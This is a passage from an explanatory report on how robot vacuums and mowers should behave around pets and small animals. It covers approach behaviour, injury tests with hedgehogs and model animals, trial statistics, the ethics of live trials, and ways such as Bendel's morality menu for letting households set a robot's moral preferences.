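| Speed | Slow down early, then keep the speed constant | Inference; dogs notice changes of speed, which need not frighten them |
| Distance | Start turning about 1.5 metres away and pass at about one metre | Inference from one dog's alert distance |
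| Noise | Send messages to the phone instead of beeping; lower the suction gradually | Survey evidence on beeps; inference on suction |
| Escape routes | Never drive between the animal and its way out; stay out of its refuges | Inference, supported by the design of Cat Royale |
| Schedule | Clean while the animal is out or in another room | Inference |
| Gradual introduction | Begin with the robot switched off and increase movement and noise in steps | Mixed evidence: the dog in the pilot got used to the robot, but some dogs in the survey did not |

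A robot with two driven wheels needs no extra hardware to move in smooth curves, because it can turn one wheel faster than the other. If the wheels are a distance w apart and the robot follows a curve of radius R at speed v, the outer wheel travels at v(1 + w/2R) and the inner one at v(1 − w/2R). For wheels 24 centimetres apart, a curve of one metre and a speed of 30 centimetres a second, the wheel speeds are 33.6 and 26.4 centimetres a second. Many robots turn on the spot to keep their lanes neat, so the manufacturer would have to accept slightly untidier cleaning around pets.

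Driving slowly also keeps the robot near the animal for longer. At 30 centimetres a second, a robot takes about ten seconds to get from 1.5 metres before the dog to 1.5 metres past it, and at half that speed it takes about twenty. If the time spent near the robot upset the dog in the pilot, slowing down could make things worse. A moderate, steady speed is a reasonable compromise until somebody compares several speeds.

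The farther a robot stays from a sleeping cat, the more floor it leaves uncleaned. Staying at least 1.5 metres away would leave about 7 square metres, a third of a 20-square-metre living room. Staying one metre away would leave about 3 square metres, and the robot could return once the cat had moved. In a narrow hallway, the robot can't keep even one metre away as it passes, so it should turn back while it is still well away from the cat and clean another room. Waiting nearby with its motor running would prolong the disturbance.

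Scheduling may do more good than any of these refinements. If the robot runs while the dog is out for a walk, its noise and movement can't disturb the dog. A cat can stay in a closed room with water, a litter tray and a place to hide while the robot cleans the rest of the home. During the first few weeks, it would be better to run the robot only when someone is home to watch how the animal reacts and switch the robot off if necessary.

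Gradual introduction is the choice most likely to fail if the owner is impatient. The robot can first stand switched off in the room for a few days with treats nearby, then drive briefly at its lowest suction setting while the animal is free to leave. Each step should begin only once the animal ignores the previous one. An animal that is frightened every time may become more sensitive instead of getting used to the robot. The dog in the pilot got used to a small robot in her own living room within six passes, but she still reacted badly to delivery robots outside, despite earlier attempts to train her out of it. If a pet remains frightened, the owner should stop the introduction and keep the two apart.

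## Testing whether the robot is safe for animals

A manufacturer can call its robot safe for pets without ever running it near one. Owners cannot easily check the claim, because many are out when the robot runs and an injured animal may hide.

Berger (2023) notes in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* that many robotic lawnmower models can cause serious cuts, contrary to their manufacturers' specifications. She collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts. People found about 60% of the hedgehogs more than 12 hours after the injury, and at least 47% did not survive. Berger could not prove which machines were responsible, since string trimmers also cut hedgehogs.

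A test of a household robot has to measure contact, injury, recognition, stress and recovery separately, because a robot can do well on one and badly on another. It might recognise a cat and still catch its tail, or avoid a lizard it mistook for a sock. It might keep a metre away from a cat but frighten it for the rest of the day.

### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

The most developed tests of this kind are for robotic mowers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rehabilitation centres. Each mower drove at four bodies, from a dependent juvenile under 200 grams to a large adult. The researchers tested each body in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing it. This made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all.

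The team graded each collision by what happened to the body. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for a robot vacuum and a small animal.

| Grade | Mower and hedgehog | Vacuum and small animal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turns away without touching it | The same |
| 1 | Nudges it, then turns away | The same |
| 2 | Flips it over or partly lifts it, then turns away | Rolls it over or pushes it along |
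| 3 | Drives onto it without breaking the skin | A brush or wheel touches it without visible damage |
| 4 | Breaks the skin | Damages the body or sweeps it into the dust bin |
| A | Drives over a small juvenile, with the blades passing above it | No equivalent, because the roller reaches the floor |

No mower scored a 0. Even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and no model detected the juveniles under 200 grams. In 36 tests, the blades passed above a juvenile without visible harm. The mowers broke the skin in 45 of the other 180 tests, or 25%, and 11 of the 18 models did so at least once. The injuries ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

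Brand was a poor guide to safety. One Honda model broke the skin in eight of nine graded tests, while another broke it in none of twelve.

Mowers with fixed blades broke the skin in 27 of 50 tests. Those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, did so in 18 of 130. The difference is large, but the analysis treated every test as separate evidence even though up to 12 came from the same machine. When the team later allowed for differences between models, it found little evidence that any single feature mattered. That analysis included only two mowers with fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Buyers would learn more from a test of the whole machine than from a list of its features.

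### The proposed hedgehog safety test

The team's tests on dead hedgehogs could not show how live ones behave. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) therefore placed each of 50 rehabilitated hedgehogs in front of a mower with its blades removed. The mower approached at 38 centimetres a second, and the team stopped it half a metre away, or one metre away for the first ten animals. One person held a rope tied to the mower, another stood ready to press the stop button, and the hedgehogs' carer waited beside the animal to pick it up if necessary.

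In 100 approaches, the hedgehogs ran away 15 times and curled up only once. In 43 approaches, they stood with their snouts tucked in, although the team had placed them in that position at the start. A test that used only curled-up hedgehogs would therefore have covered only a rare reaction.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues then tested 19 models on dead hedgehogs in six positions for *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023). They invited manufacturers to take part, but only two supplied mowers. Again, only some models injured the bodies. The risk was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall and lower for taller ones.

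From these results, the team designed a standard test with two sizes of dummy, one 7 centimetres tall and the other at least 10. Each dummy stands on a coconut mat for 60 trials, 20 facing the mower and 20 turned to each side. A mower fails if any trial is graded 4. It may be labelled safe for hedgehogs if no trial is graded above 2, but a mower with a grade 3 and no grade 4 gets no label. The team chose 60 trials per dummy partly because, in computer simulations, estimates of the injury risk improved much less beyond about 50.

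The aim is to add the test to the European safety standard for robotic mowers. In December 2023, the dummy was still in development and the procedure needed validation. It is unclear whether the standards committee has since adopted the test, so a mower sold as hedgehog-friendly in 2026 may not have passed it.

### From blades to brushes

Much of the method would work indoors. Testers could grade contact the same way, start the robot far enough away to reach full speed, and choose postures by watching live animals. The mower in the live trials was slightly faster than a typical robot vacuum.

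An animal's size would affect its risk differently with a robot vacuum than with a robot mower. A mower's blades may pass above a very small animal, and a tall one is more likely to make the mower turn back, so animals between these sizes are most at risk. A vacuum's roller touches the floor, so a small lizard has no safe space underneath.

The injuries would differ too. A brush can wind up fur, twist a leg or crush an animal without breaking the skin. The mower tests found no clear difference between frozen and thawed hedgehogs, although only 12 tests used frozen ones. But a roller might well push a stiff lizard along the floor and bend a limp one into the opening, so an indoor dummy needs flexible joints. It could also have a tail that comes off at a set force, because many lizards shed their tails when grabbed. Testers could check the dummies against lizards and hamsters that had died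 naturally, as the mower team used hedgehogs that had died in care.

### A test for a robot vacuum

The table sets out a possible test. Its limits are untested suggestions.

| Measure | How to test it | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Film 300 runs at each animal model | No contact with a brush or wheel |
| Injury | Put force sensors and breakaway parts in the models | No damage; at most 1.6 newtons from a side-brush tip on a cat's or dog's paw |
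| Recognition | Compare the robot's log with the film, and add socks and cables as decoys | Publish misses and false alarms separately |
| Stress | Film pets with the robot and on a similar day without it | No more than brief, mild signs |
| Recovery | Observe the pet for 24 hours afterwards | Normal behaviour within 30 minutes |

The models should include a lizard, a thin snake, a hamster, a ladybird, and a cat-sized body with a tail and paw. Testers should warm the cat and the hamster and leave the others at room temperature, so that a thermal camera detects roughly the heat it would from live animals. They could test each model in three typical postures, which for a lizard might be stretched out, curled up and pressed against the skirting board. Combining the three postures with four kinds of light (daylight, low sun, a lamp and darkness) and five floor coverings would give 60 combinations.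 Testing each combination five times would take 300 runs, or ten hours per model at two minutes a run.

A suitable force limit is harder to choose because it has to depend on the width of the part that touches the animal. In *Influence of experimental protocol on response rate and repeatability*, Harris, Murrell and colleagues (2015) pressed rounded tips against the legs and breastbones of 12 healthy dogs and stopped when a dog reacted. The dogs reacted at an average of 4.2 newtons with a tip 2 millimetres wide and 7.6 newtons with one 8 millimetres wide.

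The force at which dogs reacted also varied greatly, so a limit set at the average would be too high for many of them. The suggested limit of 1.6 newtons is one standard deviation below the average for the narrow tip. Dogs probably react to forces well below those that injure them. *Validation of a Modified Algometer to Measure Mechanical Nociceptive Thresholds* reports reactions at 5 to 6 newtons and a cut-off of 18 newtons to avoid tissue damage. These figures come from dogs, so they are only a rough guide for cats and are not useful for lizards.

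Force limits set for people would be far too high for animals. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses a limit of 140 newtons for slow contact with a person, based on an industrial robot standard. This is about 18 times the average force at which the dogs reacted to the 8-millimetre tip.

The wheels are a bigger problem than the side brush. A four-kilogram robot weighs about 39 newtons. If each driven wheel carries 15 newtons, it would press on a paw with about twice the force that made the dogs react to the widest tip, though over a larger area. Making the robot much lighter would be difficult, so testers should check that its wheels cannot climb onto the model paw.

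### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of encounters. If the trials are independent, the probability that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be up to about 1%. The safest mower in the 2021 experiments never went beyond grade 2, but it had only ten graded tests, so by the same formula its rate of worse collisions could be as high as 26%. If a mower had no failures in the proposed hedgehog test's 60 trials with one dummy, its failure rate could still be up to 4.9%. A mower that injured one hedgehog in 100 would have a 55% chance of passing all 60.

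Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often the robot meets the animal. A lizard may escape once in several years, but a robot that passes a cat every day and fails 1% of the time would fail three or four times a year. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each.

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The manufacturer could not then rerun the test and report only a clean series, because a robot with a 1% failure rate will complete about one in 20 series of 300 trials without a failure. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance and publish the results of every series.

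The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the same robot meets the same lizard model in the same light 300 times, its software may do the same thing each time, and the 300 runs may provide little more information than one. Varying the conditions helps, but the 1% limit then applies only to the average failure rate across those conditions. If 75 of the 300 runs take place in darkness and the robot passes them all, the failure rate in darkness could still be as high as 3.9%.

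### Trials with live pets

Tests with model animals cannot show whether a robot frightens a cat. Once the robot has passed those tests, it could meet live cats and dogs in a room with at least two exits, a high perch and a hiding place the robot cannot enter. The testers should remove the brushes and cover the suction opening, but keep the motor noise. The owner should be there, and nobody should carry the animal in or use food to keep it near the robot.

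Observers who don't know what the robot is doing should score the animal's behaviour from video, a safeguard the pilot with one dog lacked. To measure recovery, testers could borrow the schedule from *Evaluation of Cannabidiol Oil's Effects on Sedation*, in which Wanapinit, Niyom and colleagues (2025) scored cats' fear and resistance to handling before giving them a drug and then seven times over the next 24 hours.

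The testers should stop the robot if it touches the animal, or if the animal flees, hisses, growls or freezes for more than ten seconds. An animal that has not returned to normal after half an hour, or avoids the room the next day, should not take part again. If two of the first ten animals react this way, the testers should end the trial and the manufacturer should change the robot. Even if none of 20 cats showed distress, up to 14% of similar cats might still do so.

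Researchers usually justify experiments on animals by the "3Rs": replacing animals where possible, reducing their number and refining procedures to limit suffering. The Danish authorities licensed the trials by Rasmussen and colleagues. The team tested each hedgehog twice to keep the number of animals down, and argued that only live animals could show how hedgehogs react. The same argument supports watching how cats react to a robot, but not running a robot at a live lizard to see whether the brush injures it, since researchers can test that on a model.

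Nannoni and Mancini (2024), in *Toward an integrated ethical review process*, object that the 3Rs treat animals as tools. They want research to be relevant to the animals taking part, give them equal consideration whatever their species, protect their welfare and seek their consent. Under their proposal, a guardian and an ethics board consent on the animal's behalf, and the animal must be able to withdraw, for example through an escape route. The hedgehogs could not fully withdraw because a fence kept them in the test area.

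A cat that leaves during a test has clearly withdrawn, but testers should not treat staying as consent. A cat that stays may be curious or frozen with fear, and it cannot know what the robot will do next.

The best argument for live trials is that cats will otherwise first meet the robot at home, perhaps with nobody watching. A short trial that the cat can easily leave is milder than such a meeting. This argument justifies exposing a cat to the robot's normal behaviour, but not driving the robot closer and closer to find out when the cat panics.

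The law may not require a licence for mild tests. *The influence of facility and home pen design* reports that a British Home Office inspector did not consider a pressure test on dogs a regulated procedure. The dogs were free to move away from the instrument. A manufacturer should still ask an independent ethics board to review its plans, because its own staff have an interest in finishing the trial.

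### How a passed test can mislead

A robot may pass because its designers have adapted it to the test. If it learns to recognise one rubber lizard, it may still miss a real one. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that a faulty dummy could lead manufacturers to change their mowers in ways that harm hedgehogs. The testing laboratory could reduce these risks by keeping some dummy animals secret and replacing them regularly.

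The robot may also avoid an animal by accident. In the 2023 mower tests, one mower turned away before touching a hedgehog, but drove onto the body when the team repeated the test. The team suspected that the mower had turned away the first time because it detected something in the background, perhaps their camera. Testers can check for this by repeating some runs without the model animal to see whether the robot still turns away.

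Even a sound result applies only to the robot as tested. A software update can change what the robot recognises, and dust on its camera can hide a lizard that it would have seen when new. The laboratory should buy its robots from a shop, test some after several months of use, and repeat the tests after any update that affects recognition or movement.

A label can also suggest more than the test covered. A robot that passed only with model animals might be labeled "safe for pets" although nobody had checked whether it frightens cats. An owner who trusted the label might stop closing the terrarium properly or start leaving the cat alone with the robot running. A more accurate label would name the animals and harms tested, for example "did not touch a model lizard in 300 trials; not tested for fear in cats".

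## Ways to give the robot a user's moral preferences

A laboratory can test whether a robot goes round a spider, but it can't determine whether the robot should. People disagree about this, sometimes within one household, so someone has to choose the rule and give it to the robot. There are five main ways to do this.

| Way | How a rule about spiders gets into the robot | How the owner changes it later |
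|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer decides | Engineers write one rule for all customers | Only through a software update, if the manufacturer offers one |
| The buyer picks a model | The shop sells one robot that spares spiders and another that does not | By buying a different robot |
| The user sets a menu | The user moves a switch for spiders | By moving it back |
| The robot learns | Software infers the rule from what the user does about spiders | By acting differently until the software catches up |
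| The user gives instructions | The user says or types a sentence | With another sentence |

### Rules fixed before the sale

According to Bendel's *The morality menu project* (2020), manufacturers or developers usually program a moral machine's rules in advance. They therefore have to imagine a household they have never seen.

The robotics website Robohub describes a home robot, entered in a robot ethics competition, whose designers started from three principles. The robot should prevent harm to users, itself and the environment, respect people's privacy, and act as an extension of the mother, performing only tasks that she would accept. The team derived five rules from these principles. One rule lets an item's owner, and nobody else, have the robot deliver it to anyone in the house.

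None of the principles mentions animals, so a cat would presumably count as part of the environment. The third principle gives one person the final say in any family disagreement. Robohub asks its readers whether the robot would break any unspoken rules in their household. If a company sold a million robots with these five principles, some of them would break such rules.

Letting buyers choose among models allows for some of this variety. Bendel suggested in 2017 that manufacturers could offer different devices, with labels and certificates showing what each one spares, and that a buyer could have a robot modified. He compared this to the market for fair trade and organic products. But people can easily switch coffee brands every few weeks, whereas a robot vacuum may last for years, during which a child may start keeping beetles or a new partner may move in with a tarantula. Covering every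 preference would also take too many models. If a robot can either spare or vacuum up each of six kinds of animal, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, each needing its own model, and a shop might stock two or three.

### The morality menu

A menu lets one machine offer all those combinations. In a note to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, Bendel mentions two possible controls for the vacuum cleaner: a "kill button" for particular animals, or a menu that lets the user adjust the robot's morality. He had proposed such a menu several times before he sketched one for voice assistants in April 2018.

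A display lists rules of behaviour, and the user turns each one on or off with a slider. Bendel calls the result a proxy machine because it carries out moral rules on people's behalf, as Robophilosophy's *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* (2026) explains.

Bendel designed two menus in 2018. One was for assistants like Google Duplex, which makes bookings by telephone, and included a slider for choosing between a humanlike and a machine-like voice. The other let LADYBIRD's owner set the robot to spare ladybirds and vacuum up invasive or unwanted species, though summaries of the design do not list its switches. The LADYBIRD menu remained a design, and the students' prototype did not include it because they had finished the year before.

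The first working version was for a chatbot called MOBO. Robophilosophy's *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022) reports that three students, Ozan Firat, Levin Padayatty and Yusuf Or, developed it between June 2019 and January 2020. The user enters some personal information and then switches nine rules of conduct on or off. The settings determine whether MOBO pays compliments, answers with prejudice or threatens the user. It calls users by name and addresses them formally or informally.

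In 2022 Marc Heimann, another student of Bendel's, adapted the menu for Lio, a care robot from the Swiss company F&P Robotics. His prototype, CARE-MOMO, has sliders in three categories that let patients choose how the robot treats them. Heimann and Bendel planned to show the prototype to the company that October, and presented it at a robotics conference in December. *The CARE-MOMO in Florence*, also from Robophilosophy, says the talk was well received.

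Users of MOBO and Lio mostly decide how the machine will treat them, so a user who turns on threats will be the one threatened, and can turn them off again. But a vacuum cleaner's user decides what happens to a spider, and may never find out if the setting is a mistake.

Bendel also proposed a common format for such settings, the Morality Markup Language (MOML). Markup languages label the parts of a text so that software can identify what each part is for, as HTML does for web pages. According to *HTML, SSML, AIML*, a student named Alessandro Spadola examined whether existing languages were suitable and presented his results in January 2020. Giller (2020) then developed MOML in a bachelor's thesis, *Fundamentals of a new Markup Language*, basing it on the idea of the menu and on XML, a widely used system for defining such labels. He wrote a schema, which formally describes what a valid file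 may contain, and tested it in one scenario.

With such a format, a household could in principle set its preferences once and copy them to a new vacuum cleaner or a mower. A MOML rule might have "insect" in its animal field and "spare" in its action field. Both machines could read the file, but only one would spare a spider if their manufacturers disagreed about whether spiders count as insects. A schema wouldn't catch this, because it checks the form of a rule and not what its words mean. Giller suggests that later work could add a controlled vocabulary to define the terms and commands.

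| Version | Year | What exists | Published evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu for voice assistants | 2018 | Design | None |
| Menu for LADYBIRD | 2018 | Design | None |
| MOBO chatbot | 2019–20 | Working menu with nine rules | None in the published summaries |
| CARE-MOMO for Lio | 2022 | Prototype | None; tests in care facilities were to come later |
| MOML | 2020 | XML schema | None; one test scenario |

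Bendel is suitably cautious in concluding that a morality menu could be a valuable extension for certain moral machines. Students in the projects built the sliders and connected them to a machine's behaviour, but the projects do not show whether people understand the sliders or choose settings that match what they would do themselves.

Ordinary products are beginning to include similar-looking controls. In the summer of 2026, Apple gave users sliders for the speaking pace and expressivity of its assistant Siri. Robophilosophy likens these to the morality menu, whose 2018 design included a slider for the voice. But Apple's sliders change only how Siri sounds, while a morality menu would also cover how a machine treats other people and animals.

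### The fan that asked strangers

Vice's *A Fat Man and a Skinny Man Are in a Room* describes a small robot fan, built by the designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, that treated the choice of whom to cool in a room as a moral problem. The fan also had dials, which described a person, such as a middle-aged, college-educated atheist woman, rather than controlling rules.

The fan then sent its problem to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which found a worker who matched the description. In one task, a fat person who sweated a lot and a thin person who sweated less were sharing a room. The worker could point the fan at either of them or divide the air fairly, and had to explain the choice in a sentence. Some workers chose the thin person because they disliked fat people. A worker in Bangladesh divided the air between them because both felt hot.

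Rebaudengo wanted the fan to draw attention to the small moral decisions that household devices might soon have to make. He asked, for instance, whether a coffee machine that has information about its owner's heart trouble should still make coffee.

For a vacuum cleaner, the fan mainly shows that a dial should let the owner set the robot's action directly. Two middle-aged atheist women may feel differently about spiders, so the owner would not know what the robot was going to do. The same robot might spare a spider on Monday and kill one on Tuesday because a different stranger had answered. An "animal-friendly" slider from 1 to 10 would have a milder form of this problem, since nobody could tell what the robot would do to a woodlouse at a setting of 6.

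### Learning from what the user does

A robot could also work out its user's preferences by observing the user. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) presents a conceptual design for a care robot that can make moral decisions and learn morally. It outlines how a developer might proceed, rather than giving the robot fixed moral standards.

*The Enhancing Moral Machine E-MOMA* (Petakovic, 2019) describes a chatbot whose morality changes as people talk to it. Petakovic compares it to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. E-MOMA's output improved considerably when Petakovic added a grammatical analysis of each sentence that gives the object of a preposition priority over the subject. For "the spider ran under the sofa", the chatbot would therefore look first for something to say about sofas. The analysis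 may make its replies more relevant, but it does not bring them closer to anyone's moral views.

A vacuum cleaner would have little to learn from. It spends most of the day on its charger, where it can't see somebody carry a spider to the window. Suppose it did see this. If the software starts with no idea how likely the owner is to spare a spider, and the owner then spares all of the first n, a standard estimate of the probability that the owner would spare the next one is

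(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After three rescues the estimate is 80%. It reaches 95% after 18 rescues (19/20 = 0.95), which would take a year and a half at one spider a month, so the robot needs some other rule until then.

The method gets worse with two people. If one resident has rescued nine spiders and another has vacuumed up nine, the estimate is 10/20, or 50%, which is neither resident's view. The software would have to keep a separate record for each resident, which means recognising who is in the room, and it would still need a rule for when they disagree.

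Habits can be misleading too. An owner may vacuum up spiders because crouching down with a glass hurts their back. Someone who watched only the owner's behaviour would conclude that the owner doesn't mind killing spiders, although the owner might be glad of a robot that went round them.

### Instructions in plain language

Large language models offer a fifth way, because they can process preferences stated in ordinary sentences. In his 2025 article *The Universal Robot of the 21st Century*, Bendel expects these models to play a central role in how future robots communicate, perceive and move.

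Some robots already work under written rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which language models proposed tasks for robots in office buildings. DeepMind gave the models a "robot constitution" that instructed them to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. In 2025 the company described a method for generating such rules from data, including injury reports, and introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing a model's judgement about physical safety. A ban on tasks involving animals works for a robot arm that can pick another task, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean a floor where a cat may be lying.

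The closest evidence on giving a robot moral rules written by its user comes from a chatbot. In *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering*, Rellstab and Bendel (2025) gave a customised version of ChatGPT instructions and a collection of netiquettes, the conduct rules that online communities write for their members. When pupils aged 14 to 16 tested it, the chatbot did significantly better than the standard GPT-4o model in politeness, appropriateness and clarity. Written rules can therefore change how a model talks, but rules about how to treat a spider would be harder to apply because the robot first has to recognise the spider.

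A model may also respond to details that ought not to matter. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave three open-source models dilemmas about whether to let some people die to save others, and added an age, nationality and gender to the prompts. These details, especially nationality, significantly influenced the models' decisions. The models were older than today's and the dilemmas are far removed from household cleaning, but a manufacturer should still check that a robot behaves the same way whoever tells it to "leave the beetles alone".

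Suppose a parent tells the robot, "Leave the beetles alone and get rid of the spiders, but not while my son is watching." No ordinary menu has a switch for that last condition. A language model could translate the sentence once into settings for a fixed decision tree. This would be safer than having the model interpret the sentence at every encounter, because its answers might vary and nobody could test them all in advance. The app could then show the parent these settings to confirm, with a warning that the robot can't tell whether the boy is watching.

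### A menu for a cat, a beetle lover and a spider phobia

Whether the user or a language model fills in the menu, the result depends on how well someone has designed the settings. The menu below is an untested example for a home with a cat, a child who loves beetles and an adult who is afraid of spiders.

| Animal | Choices | Default setting | This household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Pass at a distance; stay out of its room | Pass at a distance | Stay out of its room |
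| Beetles, including ladybirds | Go round; go round and tell me; vacuum up | Go round | Go round and tell me |
| Spiders | Go round; go round and tell me; vacuum up | Go round | In dispute |
| Other insects | Go round; go round and tell me; vacuum up | Go round | Go round |
| Small animal the robot can't identify | Go round; go round and tell me | Go round and tell me | Go round and tell me |

Each option in the robot's settings should describe what the robot will do. A switch labeled "Spiders: on" could mean that the robot spares spiders or that it hunts them. "Protect spiders: off" is only slightly better, because it leaves out what the robot will do instead. The option "Vacuum up" also needs a short explanation that this usually kills the animal, possibly slowly. A gentler word such as "remove" might make someone think the robot carries spiders outside.

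Before choosing, the adult also needs to know that the robot can reach only spiders on the floor, while many of those that frighten people sit on walls and ceilings. Vacuuming up the spiders on the floor would kill animals without making the adult feel much safer.

Animal names also cause problems. A child who loves beetles may count woodlice as beetles, though they are crustaceans. Carpet beetles are beetles, and some look like tiny patterned ladybirds, but their larvae eat wool. If the parents want them gone and the child wants every beetle spared, a single switch for beetles can't satisfy both. Pictures beside each label would at least show the family which animals they disagree about.

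**Default settings.** Some owners will never open the menu, so the manufacturer's default will be their only rule. The example's defaults favour mistakes that an owner can undo. A robot that wrongly goes round a spider can pick up the missed dust the next day, but nobody can bring back a spider that it wrongly vacuumed up. By default, the robot sends a message only about an animal it can't identify, because the animal could be somebody's pet lizard.

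The app could instead ask about spiders during set-up, with no answer selected in advance. That would reveal more about what people want, but someone impatient to see the new robot work may tap any answer. Most people will probably read no more than one question.

If a software update lets the robot recognise woodlice, for example, which it previously treated as "other insects", the new woodlice switch should start with the household's setting for other insects. Otherwise the update could reverse the household's decision without anyone noticing.

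**Settings can conflict.** Suppose the cat rule is "pass at a distance", the spider rule is "vacuum up", and a spider is sitting half a metre from the sleeping cat. The robot can't follow both, and it should keep away from the cat because the spider can wait. A conflict between avoiding the cat and cleaning takes longer to notice. If the robot stays out of whichever room the cat is in, and the cat sleeps in the living room all day, the robot never cleans the living room, and the owner may think it is broken.

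The example allows 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations of settings. A manufacturer can test all of them in simulated encounters before selling the robot. Adding five more animals with three choices each would multiply the number by 243, to more than 26,000. Software could still check them all, but few people would want to go through a menu that long.

Conflicts between people are harder. In design sessions for shared robots, household members were unsure how a robot would handle users who wanted different things. Suppose the child wants the spiders spared too. If the robot follows the latest change, the child can reverse the adult's change to the spider setting every evening. If it always follows the more protective setting, the adult's choice has no effect. The app could let only one person change each switch, but the family would still have to agree on who that is.

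This family may have a solution that does not depend on who controls the switch. The robot could go around the spider and send its message to the child, who carries the spider outside before the adult sees it. This works if the child is at home and the spider stays put. If the spider runs under the sofa first, the adult is no better off than before.

**Showing what a switch will do.** Before the adult saves "vacuum up" for spiders, the app could apply the new setting to the robot's own records. It might report that in the past month the robot went around six objects it identified as spiders, and would have driven over all six with the new setting. It could also show the pictures. If two of them show beetles, the adult learns that the robot mistakes some beetles for spiders, which no description of the switch would have revealed. The robot would have to store pictures from inside the home,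 so a household that refuses this would see only the number.

### When the robot cannot tell the animals apart

A settings menu can list animals that the robot can't tell apart. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, from an Australian consumer group, reports that some manufacturers say they have specially trained their robots to identify pets. That would support a switch for cats, but not separate switches for beetles and spiders. According to CHOICE, recognition also helps a robot cover more of the floor, because it can push small items aside or drive over them instead of treating the area as blocked. If the robot mistook a beetle for such an item, the beetle would be worse off than if the robot had no recognition.

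The LADYBIRD prototype is an extreme case because it had only a colour sensor. If somebody had added a menu with separate switches for ladybirds and spiders, the spider switch would have done nothing, since a brown spider would not have triggered the sensor.

A robot that sometimes confuses the two animals is harder to judge. Suppose a family has set its robot to go round beetles and vacuum up spiders, and the robot meets 20 beetles and 40 spiders in a year. It recognises 80% of the beetles and 90% of the spiders, and classifies the rest as the other animal.

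| | Vacuumed up | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 beetles | 4 | 16 |
| 40 spiders | 36 | 4 |

The child saw a menu setting for the robot to go round beetles, but the robot kills one in five. The difference between the shares of spiders and beetles it vacuums up measures the effect of having two switches. It vacuums up 90% of spiders and 20% of beetles, a difference of 70 percentage points. With perfect recognition, the difference would be 100 points. If the robot could not tell the animals apart at all, it would vacuum up the same share of each, and the difference would be zero however the family set the switches.

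The surroundings also matter. In a ground-floor flat that opens onto a garden, the same robot might meet 200 beetles and 10 spiders. It would vacuum up 40 of the beetles and 9 of the spiders. About four out of five animals that it killed after identifying them as spiders would therefore be beetles, although the menu would look the same.

With a stricter threshold for vacuuming anything up, the robot might catch half of the spiders and 2% of the beetles. In the first home, that would be 20 spiders a year and one beetle every two and a half years. The adult would have to accept that the other 20 spiders survive each year, and the label should read "vacuum up when certain", so that nobody expects the robot to catch them all.

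If the robot's recognition is too poor even for that, the manufacturer should replace the two switches with a single one for small crawling animals. The child and the adult would then have to agree on one setting, which is inconvenient, but the robot couldn't carry out separate ones.

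## Whether users should set the robot's moral preferences

Even if a robot could always tell a beetle from a spider, it would still be an open question whether the family should decide what happens to either animal. Bendel's 2017 paper presenting LADYBIRD ends with a short argument for letting the household decide.

### Bendel's argument from the owner's morality

Bendel was answering critics who claim that moral machines need a global ethics, a set of rules that everyone accepts, and that attempts to build them must fail without one. His argument has two premises:

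1. In many situations in the house and garden, only the individual morality of the residents and owners counts.
2. The robot does what its owner would do, and the owner bought it for exactly that purpose.

He concludes that the robot needs no global ethics. People with different views can buy different machines, much as they choose between ordinary and fair-trade coffee.

This argument answers the critics, because a manufacturer can sell one robot that goes round spiders and another that vacuums them up without settling which is right. It shows that such robots are possible, but not that owners are entitled to choose between them. Whether they are entitled depends on what "counts" means in the first premise. If it means that nobody else is likely to interfere, the premise is true of spiders in most homes. But it could also mean that only the residents have a moral claim, which is false if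 the spider has one too.

The comparison with fair trade has the same gap. A shopper's choice of coffee also affects farmers, so the shopper's morality isn't the only one that counts. Shoppers are free to choose partly because the law already forbids the worst practices, such as forced labour, for all coffee. The comparison therefore supports letting buyers choose above a minimum standard. Unlike farmers, animals cannot organise and campaign to raise that standard.

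### Autonomy, reasonable disagreement and transparency

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) makes a fuller case for machines that adapt to their users' values. Her example is a care robot for people who are physically frail but can still make their own decisions.

She criticises a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that scores each possible action from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and the possible complications are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2, −1 and −1. Continuing to try to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. If all three duties have equal weight, persuasion has the higher total, 1 to 0. If autonomy counts double, accepting the refusal has the higher total, 2 to 0.

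The Andersons ask ethics experts which action is right in a few cases, and their software derives a general principle from the answers. Misselhorn considers this paternalistic. She follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people can agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. She infers from this that people have a moral right to make their own moral decisions.

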